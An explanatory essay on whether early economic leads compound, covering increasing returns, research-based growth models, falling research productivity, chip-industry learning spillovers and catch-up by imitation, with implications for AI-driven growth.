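# Do early economic leads compound? Increasing returns, historical divergence and catch-up, and what they imply for AI

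## What it means for an economic lead to grow

Economists have long disagreed about whether an early economic lead tends to widen or to fade. Some argue that it widens because a larger or more advanced economy can pay for more research and more specialised firms, which make it grow faster and let it pay for still more research. Others argue that being behind helps, because a latecomer can adopt methods that others spent decades working out. Pritchett (1997), in *Divergence, Big Time*, credits the economic historian Alexander Gerschenkron with popularising this second idea in 1962 as an "advantage to backwardness". David Hume had argued something similar in the eighteenth century.

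History supports both views. Britain and later the United States stayed far ahead of most of the world for generations, while Japan, South Korea and China closed much of the gap within a lifetime. The prospect of advanced AI has made the disagreement more pressing, because some writers expect AI to make growth depend so strongly on the size of an economy that followers could not keep up by copying the leaders.

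The frontier is the best technology in use anywhere, or the countries that use it. Diffusion is the spread of a technology from where it was developed to other places, by trade, teaching, migration or copying. A lead compounds when it causes the leader's advantage to grow faster than diffusion and other forces shrink it. Whether a lead is compounding depends first on which advantage one means and how one measures it.

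### Three kinds of lead

A country can lead another in total output, in output per person or in technology. Total output, or gross domestic product, is the value of everything a country produces in a year; output per person is that total divided by the population. In the International Monetary Fund projections for 2026 listed in StatisticsTimes' *Projected World GDP Ranking*, China leads the United States in total output but trails it in output per person. China's total output is 43.5 trillion international dollars, almost 1.4 times the United States' 31.8 trillion. Output per person is about 92,900 dollars in the United States, three times China's 31,000.

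An international dollar is a hypothetical currency that buys the same amount of goods in every country. Our World in Data, a publisher of long-run statistics, explains that comparisons of living standards need it because prices are generally lower in poorer countries, so market exchange rates make their economies look smaller than they are. Economists call this adjustment for price differences purchasing power parity. Market exchange rates still matter for what a country can buy abroad. At those rates, the United States also leads in total output.

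A country can work at the technological frontier in some industries even when most of its workplaces are far behind it. Human Progress' *China Nearly Enters the World Bank's High-Income Group* quotes an assessment by Our World in Data that China is a global leader in several fields, including clean energy and AI, while its output per hour worked remains much lower than in high-income countries.

These distinctions can change whether a lead appears to be growing. In a 2026 commentary on International Monetary Fund figures, the Seoul National University economist Keun Lee notes that China's total output at market prices fell from 76.6% of the American level in 2021 to 63.8% in 2025. But its output per person at purchasing power parity rose from 29.2% of the American level in 2021 to 33.5% in 2026. The American lead therefore grew by the first measure and shrank by the second over nearly the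 same period. Most of the difference comes from prices and exchange rates rather than population, which is a good reason to state the price basis along with the kind of lead.

### Three ways to measure it

One can measure a lead as an absolute gap (the leader's level minus the follower's), a relative gap (the leader's level divided by the follower's), or a time lag (how many years ago the leader was at the follower's current level). The table shows all three for output per person in the United States and Japan, using Pritchett's 1870 levels and average growth rates. Amounts are in international dollars at 1985 prices, and the time lags assume smooth growth between the dates.

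| | 1870 | 1960 | 1980 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 2,060 | 9,400 | 15,400 |
| Japan | 620 | 3,300 | 11,000 |
| Absolute gap | 1,440 | 6,100 | 4,300 |
| Relative gap | 3.3 | 2.9 | 1.4 |
| Time lag | over 70 years | about 63 years | about 13 years |

Between 1870 and 1960 Japan grew slightly faster than the United States, at 1.86% a year against 1.70%. The relative gap and the time lag both shrank, but the absolute gap more than quadrupled. A follower at a third of the leader's level has to grow three times as fast as the leader to stop the absolute gap from widening. In *The Three Eras of Global Inequality 1820–2020*, Milanovic (2024) finds a similar pattern worldwide. Over the past thirty years or so, global inequality fell because Asian incomes rose, while absolute income differences grew.

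The time lag depends on how fast the leader is growing. If the leader grows at a constant rate g, the lag is the natural logarithm of the relative gap, divided by g. When the leader's output is twice the follower's, the lag is about 35 years if the leader grows at 2% a year, but only about seven years if it grows at 10%. A short lag can therefore mean a large difference in output if the leader is growing fast.

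The relative gap is the most useful measure of whether a lead compounds. The absolute gap widens whenever two countries grow at the same percentage rate, so by that measure almost every lead in modern history has grown.

All such figures become less reliable the further back they go. The Maddison Project, which compiles the most widely used long-run estimates, warns in the documentation to Our World in Data's *GDP per capita* (2024) that no official statistics fully cover output before 1900. For earlier centuries, researchers often infer output from real wages and the share of people living in towns. New research can even change which country appears to have led. Older estimates showed the United States overtaking Britain in output per person in the early twentieth century, but the revised ones put the two level in 1880.

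### Why size might feed growth

The main reason to expect leads to compound is that ideas are non-rival, meaning that any number of people can use the same idea at once without using it up, whereas a machine or an hour of an engineer's time can serve only one purpose at a time. Jones (2019), in *Paul Romer*, a review of the work that won Romer a share of the 2018 Nobel prize in economics, gives the example of a computer factory. To double production, a firm can build an identical factory with the same number of workers and amount of material, and reuse the computer design it already has.

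Doubling the physical inputs alone therefore doubles output, so doubling both the physical inputs and the stock of useful ideas must more than double it. Economists call this property increasing returns. In symbols, let output be Y = F(A, X), where A is the stock of ideas and X is the workers, machines and materials. The second factory shows that F(A, 2X) = 2F(A, X), and F(2A, 2X) is greater than that as long as a larger stock of ideas raises output. In the simplest case, Y = A × X, doubling both quadruples output.

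Ideas also benefit people who did not pay for them, as when later inventors build on earlier inventions or firms learn from their competitors' products. These knowledge spillovers make it harder to stay ahead, because a non-rival design can serve a factory on another continent as well as it can serve a second one across the street. As Jones points out, patents and trade secrets can exclude others from an idea for a while, so how far spillovers reach depends partly on law and policy.

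Increasing returns also do not guarantee that a lead compounds, even if no ideas leave the country. They describe how much output an economy gets from given inputs, whereas compounding depends on growth rates. If two closed economies differ in size but their ideas and workforces all grow by the same percentage each year, the relative gap between them never changes, even if both have strongly increasing returns. The lead compounds only if being larger also makes an economy grow faster, and models of research-based growth disagree about whether it does.

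### A test for compounding

A single equation captures the issue. Suppose a country's growth rate depends on its own output:

g = kY^e

In the model g = kY^e, g is an economy's growth rate, Y is its output, k is a positive constant that both countries share, and e sets how growth responds to size. The relative gap, which is the leader's output divided by the follower's, grows at the difference between their growth rates, k(Y_leader^e − Y_follower^e). If e is above zero, the larger economy grows faster and the gap widens. If e is zero, both grow at the rate k and the gap stays constant. If e is below zero, the smaller economy grows faster and the gap shrinks towards one.

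The case e = 1 shows how violent the effect can be. Growth is then proportional to output, and solving the equation gives

Y(t) = Y0 / (1 − kY0t)

where Y0 is output at the start and t is time. Let the leader begin at 2 and the follower at 1, and set k at 0.01 a year, so that they start out growing at 2% and 1%.

| Year | kt | Leader's output | Follower's output | Relative gap | Leader's growth rate | Follower's growth rate |
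|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2% | 1% |
| 25 | 0.25 | 4 | 1.33 | 3 | 4% | 1.3% |
| 40 | 0.40 | 10 | 1.67 | 6 | 10% | 1.7% |
| 49 | 0.49 | 100 | 1.96 | 51 | 100% | 2.0% |

For the first 25 years, little seems to happen. Then the leader's growth rate rises sharply, while the follower's has barely changed. Growth is superexponential when its percentage rate keeps rising. *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025) applies the same equation to economies transformed by AI.

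The time lag stays at fifty years throughout these 49 years. The follower travels along the same path as the leader and reaches the leader's starting level of 2 in year 50, but the gap in output that a fifty-year lag produces changes along the way. In this model the lag is fixed for any value of e, and e determines whether the ratio of the leader's output to the follower's grows, stays constant or shrinks. Closing the lag takes something the equation leaves out, such as copying.

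The formula makes the leader's output infinite in year 50, which is impossible in a real economy. More realistically, growth would speed up for a time and then level off. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) describes a similar path for progress in AI research, though not for whole economies, in which growth accelerates and then settles at a very fast but steady exponential rate. In the example above, a ceiling of 4% a year would stop the leader's acceleration in year 25. The follower would reach the same growth rate in year 75, and the relative gap would then stop growing and stay at about 7.4.

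When two economies grow exponentially at the same rate, the ratio of their sizes stays constant. Forethought gives the example of an American economy eight times the size of the British one, which with equal growth rates will still be eight times as large a century later. This is true at 2% a year and at 20%. Fast growth in the leading economy is therefore not evidence that its lead compounds. One has to know whether followers are growing more slowly and, if so, whether that is because they are smaller or less advanced.

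It is not entirely clear what value of e fits the real world. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, notes that output per person at the frontier has grown at a constant rate for about 150 years, which suggests an e near zero. He also notes that the growth of total world output sped up greatly over the past 10,000 years, which suggests an e above zero.

### Compounding and mere persistence

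A lead can last for centuries without compounding if both countries grow at the same rate. It can also widen without compounding. Suppose e is zero, but better courts and schools let the leader grow at 3% a year while the follower grows at 2%. A lead of two to one becomes more than five to one after a century. Someone looking only at the ratio could not tell this from compounding, but the cause is the courts and schools. If the smaller country had had them instead, it would have pulled ahead.

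Lee's figures show Germany's output per person falling from 97% of the American level in 2011 to 81% in 2026. This is hard to explain as compounding. Lee attributes the parallel fall in Germany's relative total output partly to energy-price shocks, which the American lead did not cause, and to weakening competitiveness in cars and semiconductors.

The much larger divergence between rich and poor countries poses the same problem. Pritchett estimates that the richest country's output per person was about 9 times the poorest's in 1870 and 45 times in 1990. (The 1870 figure rests on his assumption that no country could have fallen below 250 dollars a head.) But he also notes that American growth did not speed up over this period. A trend line fitted to 1870 to 1929 predicts American output per person in 1994 to within 10%. If the lead had been raising American growth in the way the table above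 shows, that growth should have accelerated as the country got richer. This is evidence against simple compounding, but it doesn't quite rule it out. k might have been falling for everyone at once, which would have held the leader's growth steady while smaller or poorer economies still fell behind.

The two can also be hard to tell apart. Wealth pays for schools and courts, so an advantage that looks external may itself be a product of the lead. A useful test is whether the follower would grow as fast as the leader if it had the leader's size or technology but was otherwise unchanged.

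### Four conditions

For a lead to compound in practice, four things have to be true together.

1. Growth rises with size, or with whatever the country leads in. This is the requirement that e be above zero.

2. The gains stay inside the country. If knowledge flows freely across borders, each country's growth depends on the combined output of both. Economies of size 2 and 1 would then both grow at the rate 3k, and the ratio would stay at two even as growth accelerated. Forethought makes the same point about trade: among countries that trade extensively, the bloc as a whole is the unit whose size counts.

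3. Followers copy too slowly to offset the leader's faster growth. In the worked example, copying would have to add one percentage point a year to the follower's growth at the start to hold the ratio at two, then two points by year 25 and five by year 40. A pace of diffusion that was ample under slow growth can fall short under fast growth.

4. Nothing else erodes the lead. War, bad policy or an ageing workforce can cost a country its position however strong the feedback from size to growth. So can physical limits: a leader that reaches the end of what technology allows stops growing, and the countries behind it then have time to catch up.

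## Whether larger economies grow faster in growth theory

Growth theory usually starts from a model that Robert Solow published in 1956. In this model, a lead in capital (machines, buildings and other produced equipment) shrinks over time, because each extra machine adds less output than the one before if the workforce and technology stay the same. Size gives no advantage either, because doubling both workers and capital exactly doubles output. A country of 100 million people therefore produces no more per person than a country of ten million with the same technology and saving rate.

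Suppose two countries have equal workforces and the same technology. Each saves a fifth of its output and loses a twentieth of its capital to wear every year, and output rises with the cube root of capital. The leader has eight times the follower's capital but only twice its output. The leader's capital equals four years of its output, so its saving only replaces what wears out and its economy does not grow. The follower's capital equals one year of its output, so saving adds 20% to its capital in the first year and wear removes 5%. Its capital therefore grows by 15%, which raises its output by about 5%. The ratio of the leader's output to the follower's falls from 2 to about 1.3 after 20 years and 1.1 after 40, without any copying or foreign investment.

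For the same reason, more saving cannot keep an economy growing for ever. Jones (1995) points out in *Time Series Tests of Endogenous Growth Models* that long-run growth in Solow's model depends on technological progress that comes from outside the model. The model therefore predicts what happens to a lead in capital, but not what happens to a lead in technology.

### Growth from within the economy

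In the 1980s Paul Romer and Robert Lucas built models in which the economy generates its own growth. In Romer's 1986 model, firms invest in knowledge and some of it spreads to other firms, so the return on investment need not fall as knowledge accumulates. Under his assumptions, a large country could grow faster than a small one indefinitely. In Lucas's 1988 model, growth depends instead on how much of their time people spend building skills, so a country with twice the population but the same schooling grows no faster.

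A simpler family of models from the same period treats machines and skills as one broad kind of capital whose returns never diminish. Two countries that invest the same share of output then grow at the same rate, and a gap between them neither narrows nor widens. In these models, a permanent rise in the investment rate also raises growth permanently. Jones tested this prediction on rich countries after 1950. He found that the effect on growth lasted at most eight to ten years, and that an extra percentage point of investment eventually raised output per person by only about 1%, roughly as Solow's model predicts. Schooling poses a similar problem for Lucas's model. The average American adult had 9.3 years of education in 1950 and 12.6 in 1986, but growth did not rise.

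Romer's second model, which most later work builds on, gets its increasing returns from non-rival ideas, as in the example of the second computer factory. In *Growth and Ideas*, Jones (2004) explains why skills do not produce increasing returns in the same way. A scientist who understands a chip design can work in only one place at a time, so a second factory can reuse the design but needs its own trained team.

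Growth models with increasing returns have to explain how invention is paid for. Under perfect competition, firms pay workers and the owners of machines what the last unit of each adds to output. With constant returns to workers and machines, those payments use up all the revenue and leave nothing for the inventor. Romer (1989) therefore assumes in *Endogenous Technological Change* (journal version 1990) that inventors can partly exclude others from using their designs, which lets them charge more than the cost of production. Growth in his model depends on the stock of human capital, meaning the skilled people who could do research, and a large population alone is not enough to generate it.

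### How research turns into growth

An idea production function shows how many new ideas an economy gets from its research. A general form is

dA/dt = c × R^m × A^p

In this equation A is the stock of ideas, dA/dt is how fast it grows, R is the research input (usually the number of researchers) and c is a constant. The exponent m allows for duplication. If two laboratories often make the same discovery, doubling the researchers less than doubles the discoveries, and m is below one. The exponent p describes how existing ideas affect the search for new ones. Jones compares a negative p to fishing in a pond, where each catch makes the next fish harder to find. A positive p means earlier discoveries make today's researchers more productive.

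Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of ideas:

g = c × R^m × A^(p − 1)

If p is exactly 1, the last term disappears and growth depends only on the amount of research. A constant number of researchers produces constant percentage growth, and a larger number produces faster growth. Romer's 1990 model works this way, as do the models published soon afterwards by Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt and by Gene Grossman and Elhanan Helpman. With m equal to 1, a country with twice the workforce and the same share of it in research grows twice as fast per person. Economists call this a strong scale effect. Jones (1998) notes in *Growth* the awkward consequence that if the population grows exponentially, so does the growth rate of income per person.

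If p is below 1, each percentage gain in the stock of ideas takes more research than the last. Growth can then be steady only if research keeps expanding. Let n be the growth rate of research. For g to stay constant, R^m has to grow as fast as A^(1 − p), so m × n = (1 − p) × g, and

g = m × n / (1 − p)

Long-run growth therefore depends on how fast research grows, not on its amount. If m is 1, p is 0.5 and research grows at 1% a year, ideas grow at 2% a year in both large and small countries.

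Size still affects the level of income, which is known as a weak scale effect. Along the steady path, the stock of ideas is proportional to R^(m/(1 − p)). If m is 1, doubling research eventually quadruples the stock of ideas when p is 0.5, doubles it when p is zero and raises it by 26% when p is −2. The larger country grows faster while it moves towards its higher level, then grows at the same rate as the smaller one.

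If p is above 1, existing ideas speed up the discovery of new ones so much that even a fixed number of researchers produces superexponential growth. In the models above, R counts people, so a country does not get more research simply by becoming richer. If output can buy more research, as it might once machines can do the work of researchers, growth can accelerate even with p below 1.

### Research rose and growth did not

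If p = 1, growth should rise with the number of researchers, which Jones could check against American data. The number of scientists and engineers in American research and development rose from under 200,000 in 1950 to almost one million by the late 1980s. With m at 1, that fivefold rise should have taken growth from about 2% a year to about 10%. Even if duplication cut m to 0.5, growth should have more than doubled. But growth had no upward trend. American output per person grew at an average of 1.81% a year between 1880 and 1929 and 1.75% between 1929 and 1987.

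Other rich countries show the same pattern. The number of researchers in Japan rose from about 120,000 in 1965 to over 400,000 in 1987, while its total factor productivity grew more slowly. Total factor productivity is output relative to the combined quantity of labour and capital, and economists often use it as a stand-in for the stock of ideas.

Pooling the countries Jones studied leads to the same result as testing each one separately, because research rose in all of them. This addresses the objection that a country-by-country test is misleading because researchers in one country raise productivity in others. In his 2004 survey, Jones put the combined rise for the United States, Japan, Germany, France and Britain at more than eightfold between 1950 and 1993.

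Growth rates fluctuate a lot, so the test is imprecise. Comparing 1950–1987 with 1880–1929, Jones could not rule out a rise in American growth of up to 1.9 percentage points, but this is far less than the eight points that a fivefold rise in research would imply. Some other force might have slowed growth over the same decades, but it would have had to cancel an exponential increase almost exactly.

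Jones (1995) responded in *R & D-Based Models of Economic Growth* with a version of Romer's model in which p is below 1. Inventors still work for profit, but a research subsidy no longer raises the growth rate permanently. The model also allows for slower growth in future. Jones later estimated that rising population in the countries that produce ideas accounted for only about 20% of post-war American growth, with the rest coming in roughly equal parts from longer schooling and a growing share of workers in research. Neither schooling nor the research share can rise without limit.

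### Falling research productivity

If the number of researchers rises and growth does not, each researcher must be contributing less growth. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) measured this decline product by product. Its best-known case is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Keeping up that pace takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

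To get that number, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017, working paper) added up research spending by some 40 chip firms and equipment makers and divided it by the wage of highly educated workers. The result, the number of researchers the money could have hired, rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, while chip density kept growing at about 35% a year. Research productivity, the growth rate divided by the number of researchers, therefore fell by 6.8% a year. The size of the fall depends on which spending counts as chip research. It is eightfold under a narrow definition and 26-fold under a broad one, but productivity fell under every definition they used.

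Research productivity in crop yields fell by about 5% a year. In a large sample of American firms, the average decline was about 10% a year, though these data were poorer. For the American economy as a whole, research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s and research productivity has fallen 41-fold. According to MIT Sloan, the United States therefore has to double its research effort every 13 years to keep output per person growing at a constant rate.

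Whether this means that ideas are harder to find depends on what counts as one idea. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a short commentary on the paper, argues that constant percentage growth is an odd standard for researchers. Chips have become tens of millions of times denser since the early 1970s, so a doubling today adds far more transistors than a doubling did then. This is a fair objection to the paper's title, but it does not help the case for compounding, because whether a relative gap widens depends on percentage growth.

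A more direct challenge comes from *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026), which followed the patents of American firms over 45 years and found that the average number of patents per unit of research spending has risen. Firms that patent more still raise their productivity faster, by about as much as they used to, but the growth that patents do not account for has declined. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find*, an essay on an earlier version of the study, puts the rise in patents per unit of research at 50% since 1977, though the estimate is too noisy to show more than that the number has not fallen. The number of patents whose text later patents resemble, a sign that others built on them, has tripled relative to research spending. The essay argues that growth has slowed because productive firms no longer take customers from less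 productive ones as readily as they once did.

A steady number of patents per researcher implies p = 1 only if each patent raises productivity by a constant percentage. If each patent instead adds one equal-sized idea to the stock, p is zero, and growth slows unless research expands. Asterisk also reports that the stock market now values the average patent less than it used to, which counts against the constant-percentage assumption. If weaker competition explains part of the slowdown, though, Bloom and colleagues' figures overstate how fast ideas themselves are running out, and the true p is higher than their data suggest.

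### Research spread over more products

Aghion, Howitt and several others kept p = 1 and explained Jones's evidence differently. Their models build on Young's *Growth without Scale Effects* (1998). In these models, a larger economy makes more kinds of product, and each researcher improves only one of them. Suppose a country has 1,000 researchers and 100 products, or ten researchers for each. A country twice as large has 2,000 researchers and 200 products, which is again ten for each, so every product improves at the same rate. Growth depends on the share of the economy's resources that goes into research, so research policy can still raise growth permanently. The larger country gains only from having more variety, which raises its level of income but not its growth rate.

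Like Jones's model, these models imply that size does not raise long-run growth, although they are often contrasted with his. They differ from it in their explanation of why growth stayed flat while research expanded.

Jones's main objection is that the result holds only if the number of products rises exactly in proportion to population. If doubling the population raised the number of products by only 87%, each product would get 7% more researchers, and larger economies would again grow faster. If the number of products rose more than in proportion, research per product would fall, and long-run growth would again depend on population growth. Bloom and colleagues mention research finding that product variety rises with population, which gives the assumption some empirical support, but nothing in the models ensures that it holds exactly.

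The two explanations differ over what sustains growth. If p is below 1, research has to keep growing, whereas if p is 1 and products multiply, research only has to keep its share of the economy. Ha and Howitt (2006), in *Accounting for Trends in Productivity and R&D*, used this difference to compare them. The growth rate of the research workforce fell by more than two-thirds after 1953, in the United States and in the five large rich economies together, but American productivity growth had no overall trend between 1950 and 2000. Research spending stayed between 2.1% and 2.9% of American output from 1957 to 2000. These facts fit the product-line models better, and forecasts based on a p below 1 kept predicting a slowdown that had not arrived by 2000.

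Ha and Howitt acknowledge that long delays between research and its effects could hide the relationship Jones expects. The share of spending also rises substantially, rather than holding steady, if defence and space research, which grew fastest in the late 1950s and the 1960s, is excluded. Ha and Howitt's data end before the weak productivity growth of the following decades. The forecasts they rejected had predicted this weak growth, though economists disagree about its cause.

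Evidence on single products is a better test, because in the product-line models a constant number of researchers should keep improving any one product at a constant rate. Chip density is a single product line by most standards, and it took 18 times the research to hold its growth steady. Bloom and colleagues found the same pattern for individual crops. They also considered the opposite possibility, that existing products cannot improve at all and growth comes entirely from inventing new ones. In that case, the economy-wide figures, which show the 41-fold fall, apply directly. The evidence therefore better supports a p below 1, although Ha and Howitt's evidence on the research share remains unexplained.

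### A country twice as large as its rival

Suppose two countries have the same technology, schooling and share of workers in research, but one has twice the population, and no ideas pass between them from now on. The table shows how the relative gap in output per person, which starts at 1, changes. In every row, m is 1 and output per person is proportional to the stock of ideas. In every row but the last, research in both countries grows at the rate that gives the smaller one growth of 2% a year. In the last row, research is constant, and the smaller country's growth starts at 2% a year and speeds up. The table leaves out any gain from variety.

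| Model | After 50 years | After 100 years | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solow, Lucas | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| p = 1, products multiply with population | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| p = −2 | 1.25 | 1.26 | 1.26 |
| p = 0 | 1.6 | 1.9 | 2 |
| p = 0.95 | 2.6 | 6.2 | about 1 million |
| p = 1 | 2.7 | 7.4 | no limit |
| p = 1.2 | 4.2 | 243 | infinite in year 125 |

The relative gap in total output is twice as large throughout, since the larger country also has twice the people.

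The rows for 0.95 and 1 barely differ for the first 50 years, although only the first has a ceiling. Jones says the evidence does not necessarily rule out a p of 0.95. With m at 1, however, the research figures count against 0.95 almost as strongly as against 1, because growth would still have risen with research for decades.

Post-war data suggest a much smaller effect of size. On a steady path, the exponent m/(1 − p), which determines how much a doubling of size raises income, equals the growth rate of ideas divided by the growth rate of research. In Ha and Howitt's data for 1950 to 2000, American productivity grew by an average of 1.4% a year and the number of researchers in the five large economies by 4.7%. These rates give an exponent of about 0.3, so a country twice the size of its rival ends up about 23% richer per person. This figure is rough because research growth was slowing throughout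 the period.

Comparisons between countries give a similar answer. Jones's survey highlights a study by Francisco Alcalá and Antonio Ciccone that controls for differences in trade and institutions. They estimated that a 10% larger workforce is associated with about 2% higher output per worker, which implies 15% for a doubling. Their estimates under other assumptions imply anything from 7% to 32%, and some other studies find no clear effect. Countries share ideas, which should make the benefit of a country's own size look smaller than it would be in isolation. Michael Kremer's work on population and technology before 1500 covers regions that were isolated, but its results are consistent with a p below 1 as well as a p of 1.

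A lead in technology behaves differently from a lead in size. Suppose the two countries have equal populations, but one starts with twice the ideas. The ratio stays at 2 if p is 1 and grows if p is above 1. If p is below 1, the ratio shrinks even though neither country learns from the other, because the leader has already made the easier discoveries and needs more research for each further percentage gain. If p is zero and research grows at 2% a year in both countries, the ratio falls from 2 to about 1.4 after 50 years and 1.1 after 100.

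## How far and how fast knowledge spreads between countries

The comparison above treated the two countries as isolated, but real countries learn from one another. Gene Grossman and Elhanan Helpman showed in their 1991 book *Innovation and Growth in the Global Economy* that when researchers can build only on discoveries made in their own country, a small head start can permanently determine which country specialises in research. The head start stops mattering if researchers can build on discoveries made anywhere.

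Suppose developing a new product takes 1,000/K years of work, where K is the number of earlier products the researchers can learn from. The leader has developed 110 products and the follower 100. Wages are the same in both countries, and both sell to the same world market.

If knowledge doesn't cross borders, a new product takes 9.1 years of work in the leading country and 10 in the follower. Investors fund research where it is cheaper, so the leader keeps getting the new projects. Each new product adds to the leader's knowledge, K, and reduces the work needed for the next one, while the follower still needs 10 years. Once the leader has 200 products, a new one takes only 5 years of work there. The follower's researchers could then compete only by accepting half the leader's wage, and other industries pay them more than that.

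If knowledge crosses the border freely, researchers in both countries can learn from all 210 products, and a new product takes 4.8 years of work in either country. Where research happens then depends on wages and the supply of skilled workers, not on which country developed the first 110 products.

Specialising in research doesn't necessarily make a country richer than the follower. The follower can still buy the leader's products, and if both countries also make the same ordinary goods by the same methods, competition in those goods keeps wages equal between them. The follower could also take the lead if its government subsidised research until its stock of knowledge, K, exceeded the leader's. It would then keep the advantage without any subsidy.

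Most real cases probably lie between the two extremes. Suppose researchers learn only a fraction s as much from a foreign product as from a domestic one. As the leader's stock of products grows, its cost advantage then approaches 1/s instead of increasing without limit. If s is 0.3, research in the follower never costs more than about 3.3 times as much as in the leader. That gap could still be enough to keep the follower out of research.

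### What chip makers learn from each other

Semiconductor manufacturing is a good place to measure s because practice lowers costs so much. When a new memory chip enters production, as much as 90% of output can be faulty, but that share can fall below 10% as engineers refine the process.

In *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry*, Irwin and Klenow (1994) studied seven generations of DRAM, the standard working memory in computers. They had quarterly shipments for 32 firms between 1974 and 1992 but no data on costs, so they inferred each firm's costs from the market price and the firm's market share. They then estimated how much a firm's costs fell with its own past output, with that of other firms in the same country, and with that of firms abroad.

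A chipmaker's costs fell by about 20% each time its experience doubled. A chip made by another firm in the same country added 0.28 times as much to that experience as a chip the firm made itself, and a chip made abroad added 0.32 times as much. Firms therefore learned over three times as much from each chip they made as from each chip another firm made, but they learned about as much from foreign firms' chips as from domestic ones. All other firms together usually made more than three times as many chips as any single firm, so they contributed more in total to a firm's experience than its own production did.

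These numbers put a fairly tight limit on how much a lead in production is worth. At a 20% learning rate, a firm that has made a tenth as many chips as its only rival, which is abroad, would have unit costs 2.1 times the rival's if there were no spillovers. With the spillovers that Irwin and Klenow measured, its unit costs would be about 1.3 times the rival's.

A lead in one generation of chips also gave firms little advantage in the next. Irwin and Klenow found a meaningful carry-over in only two of the seven generations, and seven firms entered the 64K chip market without experience of the previous generation. Since each generation lasted three to five years, they concluded that any gains from promoting a national chip industry might be short-lived. They also found no sign that Japanese firms learned faster than others, although many people at the time believed they did.

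The estimates have some weak points. For two of the eight chip types (one generation came in two versions), the data are too imprecise to rule out much stronger spillovers within countries than between them. The effect of experience is also hard to separate from that of time, because both only increase. When Irwin and Klenow allowed costs to drift steadily over time, the average learning rate was still 18%, but the rate for 1M chips fell almost to zero. In *Learning by Doing and Spillovers* (1998), Gruber studied EPROMs, another kind of memory chip, and also found that it hardly matters whether outside experience is domestic or foreign. But he found that learning carried over from each generation to the next, which would make an early lead last longer.

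More recently, *Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector* (Goldberg, Juhász and colleagues, 2024) estimated learning rates for foundries, the factories that make chips designed by other companies, using over 17,000 survey responses from chip designers about the prices they paid between 2004 and 2019. The estimated rate was 4.5% assuming that a foundry learned only from its own output of a given type of chip, 12.4% if it also learned from its other products, and 22.3% if it also learned from foreign foundries.

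The estimate rises so much because latecomers started out with lower prices than the pioneers had. When Chinese foundries began making chips with 90-nanometre features, they charged less than Taiwanese and Japanese foundries had at first, and their prices then fell more slowly. Goldberg and colleagues attribute part of the lower starting prices to knowledge from abroad. They account for wage differences and constant subsidies, but they can't rule out extra subsidies in the first years of production. The same pattern appears in other countries and for other chips, which makes an explanation specific to China less likely.

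Goldberg and colleagues estimate a smaller spillover than Irwin and Klenow do. They find that a foundry learned about seven times as much from its own output as from the same amount of foreign output. Under this estimate, the firm with a tenth of its rival's experience would have costs around 1.7 times as high. The two studies cover different kinds of chip, so the gap between their estimates does not show that spillovers have weakened. Goldberg and colleagues also treat each country as having a single producer, so they cannot test whether knowledge spreads more easily within countries than between them.

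Studies that cover many industries find that distance matters more. In 1993 Adam Jaffe, Manuel Trajtenberg and Rebecca Henderson tested whether patents tend to cite earlier patents by nearby inventors. Because inventors in the same field often live near each other, the researchers compared each citing patent with another of similar date and subject. Patents still cited earlier ones from the same country, state and city more often than this clustering would explain. Wolfgang Keller later found that research in the large industrial economies raised productivity less in countries further away, though distance became less important between the 1970s and the 1990s.

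The chip studies may therefore be a poor guide to the rest of the economy. They compare firms that already had the trained engineers and working production lines needed to learn from a competitor. They provide little evidence about countries without a chip industry, where s could be close to zero.

### A follower that only copies

Richard Nelson and Edmund Phelps proposed a simple model of imitation in 1966. Let T be the level of technology at the frontier, which grows at a constant rate g, and A the level in a follower that invents nothing itself. Each year the follower closes a share u of the gap:

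dA/dt = u × (T − A)

Dividing both sides by A gives the follower's growth rate:

growth rate of A = u × (T/A − 1)

The further behind the follower is, the faster it grows. If the ratio T/A is large, the follower grows faster than g and the ratio falls. If the ratio is close to 1, there is little left to copy, so the follower grows more slowly than g and the ratio rises. It stops changing when the two growth rates are equal, which happens when u × (T/A − 1) = g, or

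T/A = 1 + g/u

If the frontier grows 2% a year and u is 4%, the ratio of the frontier's level to the follower's settles at 1.5. A follower that starts at a third of the frontier's level narrows the ratio from 3 to 1.7 in 25 years and to about 1.5 in 50. A country that starts level with the frontier but stops doing its own research falls behind until the ratio reaches the same 1.5. The starting position has no lasting effect, as in Grossman and Helpman's case of worldwide spillovers.

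The table shows the ratio at which the gap settles, along with the time lag, for other values of u and g.

| Share of gap closed each year (u) | Ratio at g = 2% | Time lag at g = 2% | Ratio at g = 4% | Time lag at g = 4% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3 | 55 years | 5 | 40 years |
| 2% | 2 | 35 years | 3 | 27 years |
| 4% | 1.5 | 20 years | 2 | 17 years |
| 8% | 1.25 | 11 years | 1.5 | 10 years |

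Faster growth at the frontier shortens the follower's time lag but raises the ratio of the leader's knowledge to the follower's. If the frontier grows at a constant rate g, this ratio eventually becomes constant, and the follower grows as fast as the leader. The ratio keeps rising only if the frontier keeps accelerating or copying keeps getting slower.

The model is too generous to countries that are very far behind. With u at 4%, a country at a tenth of the frontier's level would grow by 36% a year, which no country has ever sustained. One fix is to make copying depend on what the follower already knows, so that

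growth rate of A = v × (1 − A/T)

where v is the fastest the follower can grow by copying. With v at 6%, the country at a tenth of the frontier would grow by a more believable 5.4%. The ratio now settles at v/(v − g), which is again 1.5 if the frontier grows at 2%. But this works only if v is greater than g. If the most a country can manage is 1.5% a year and the frontier grows at 2%, the ratio rises for ever.

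Every follower eventually keeps pace with the frontier unless its ability to copy shrinks as it falls behind. In that case, some countries can keep falling further behind, and more will if the frontier speeds up.

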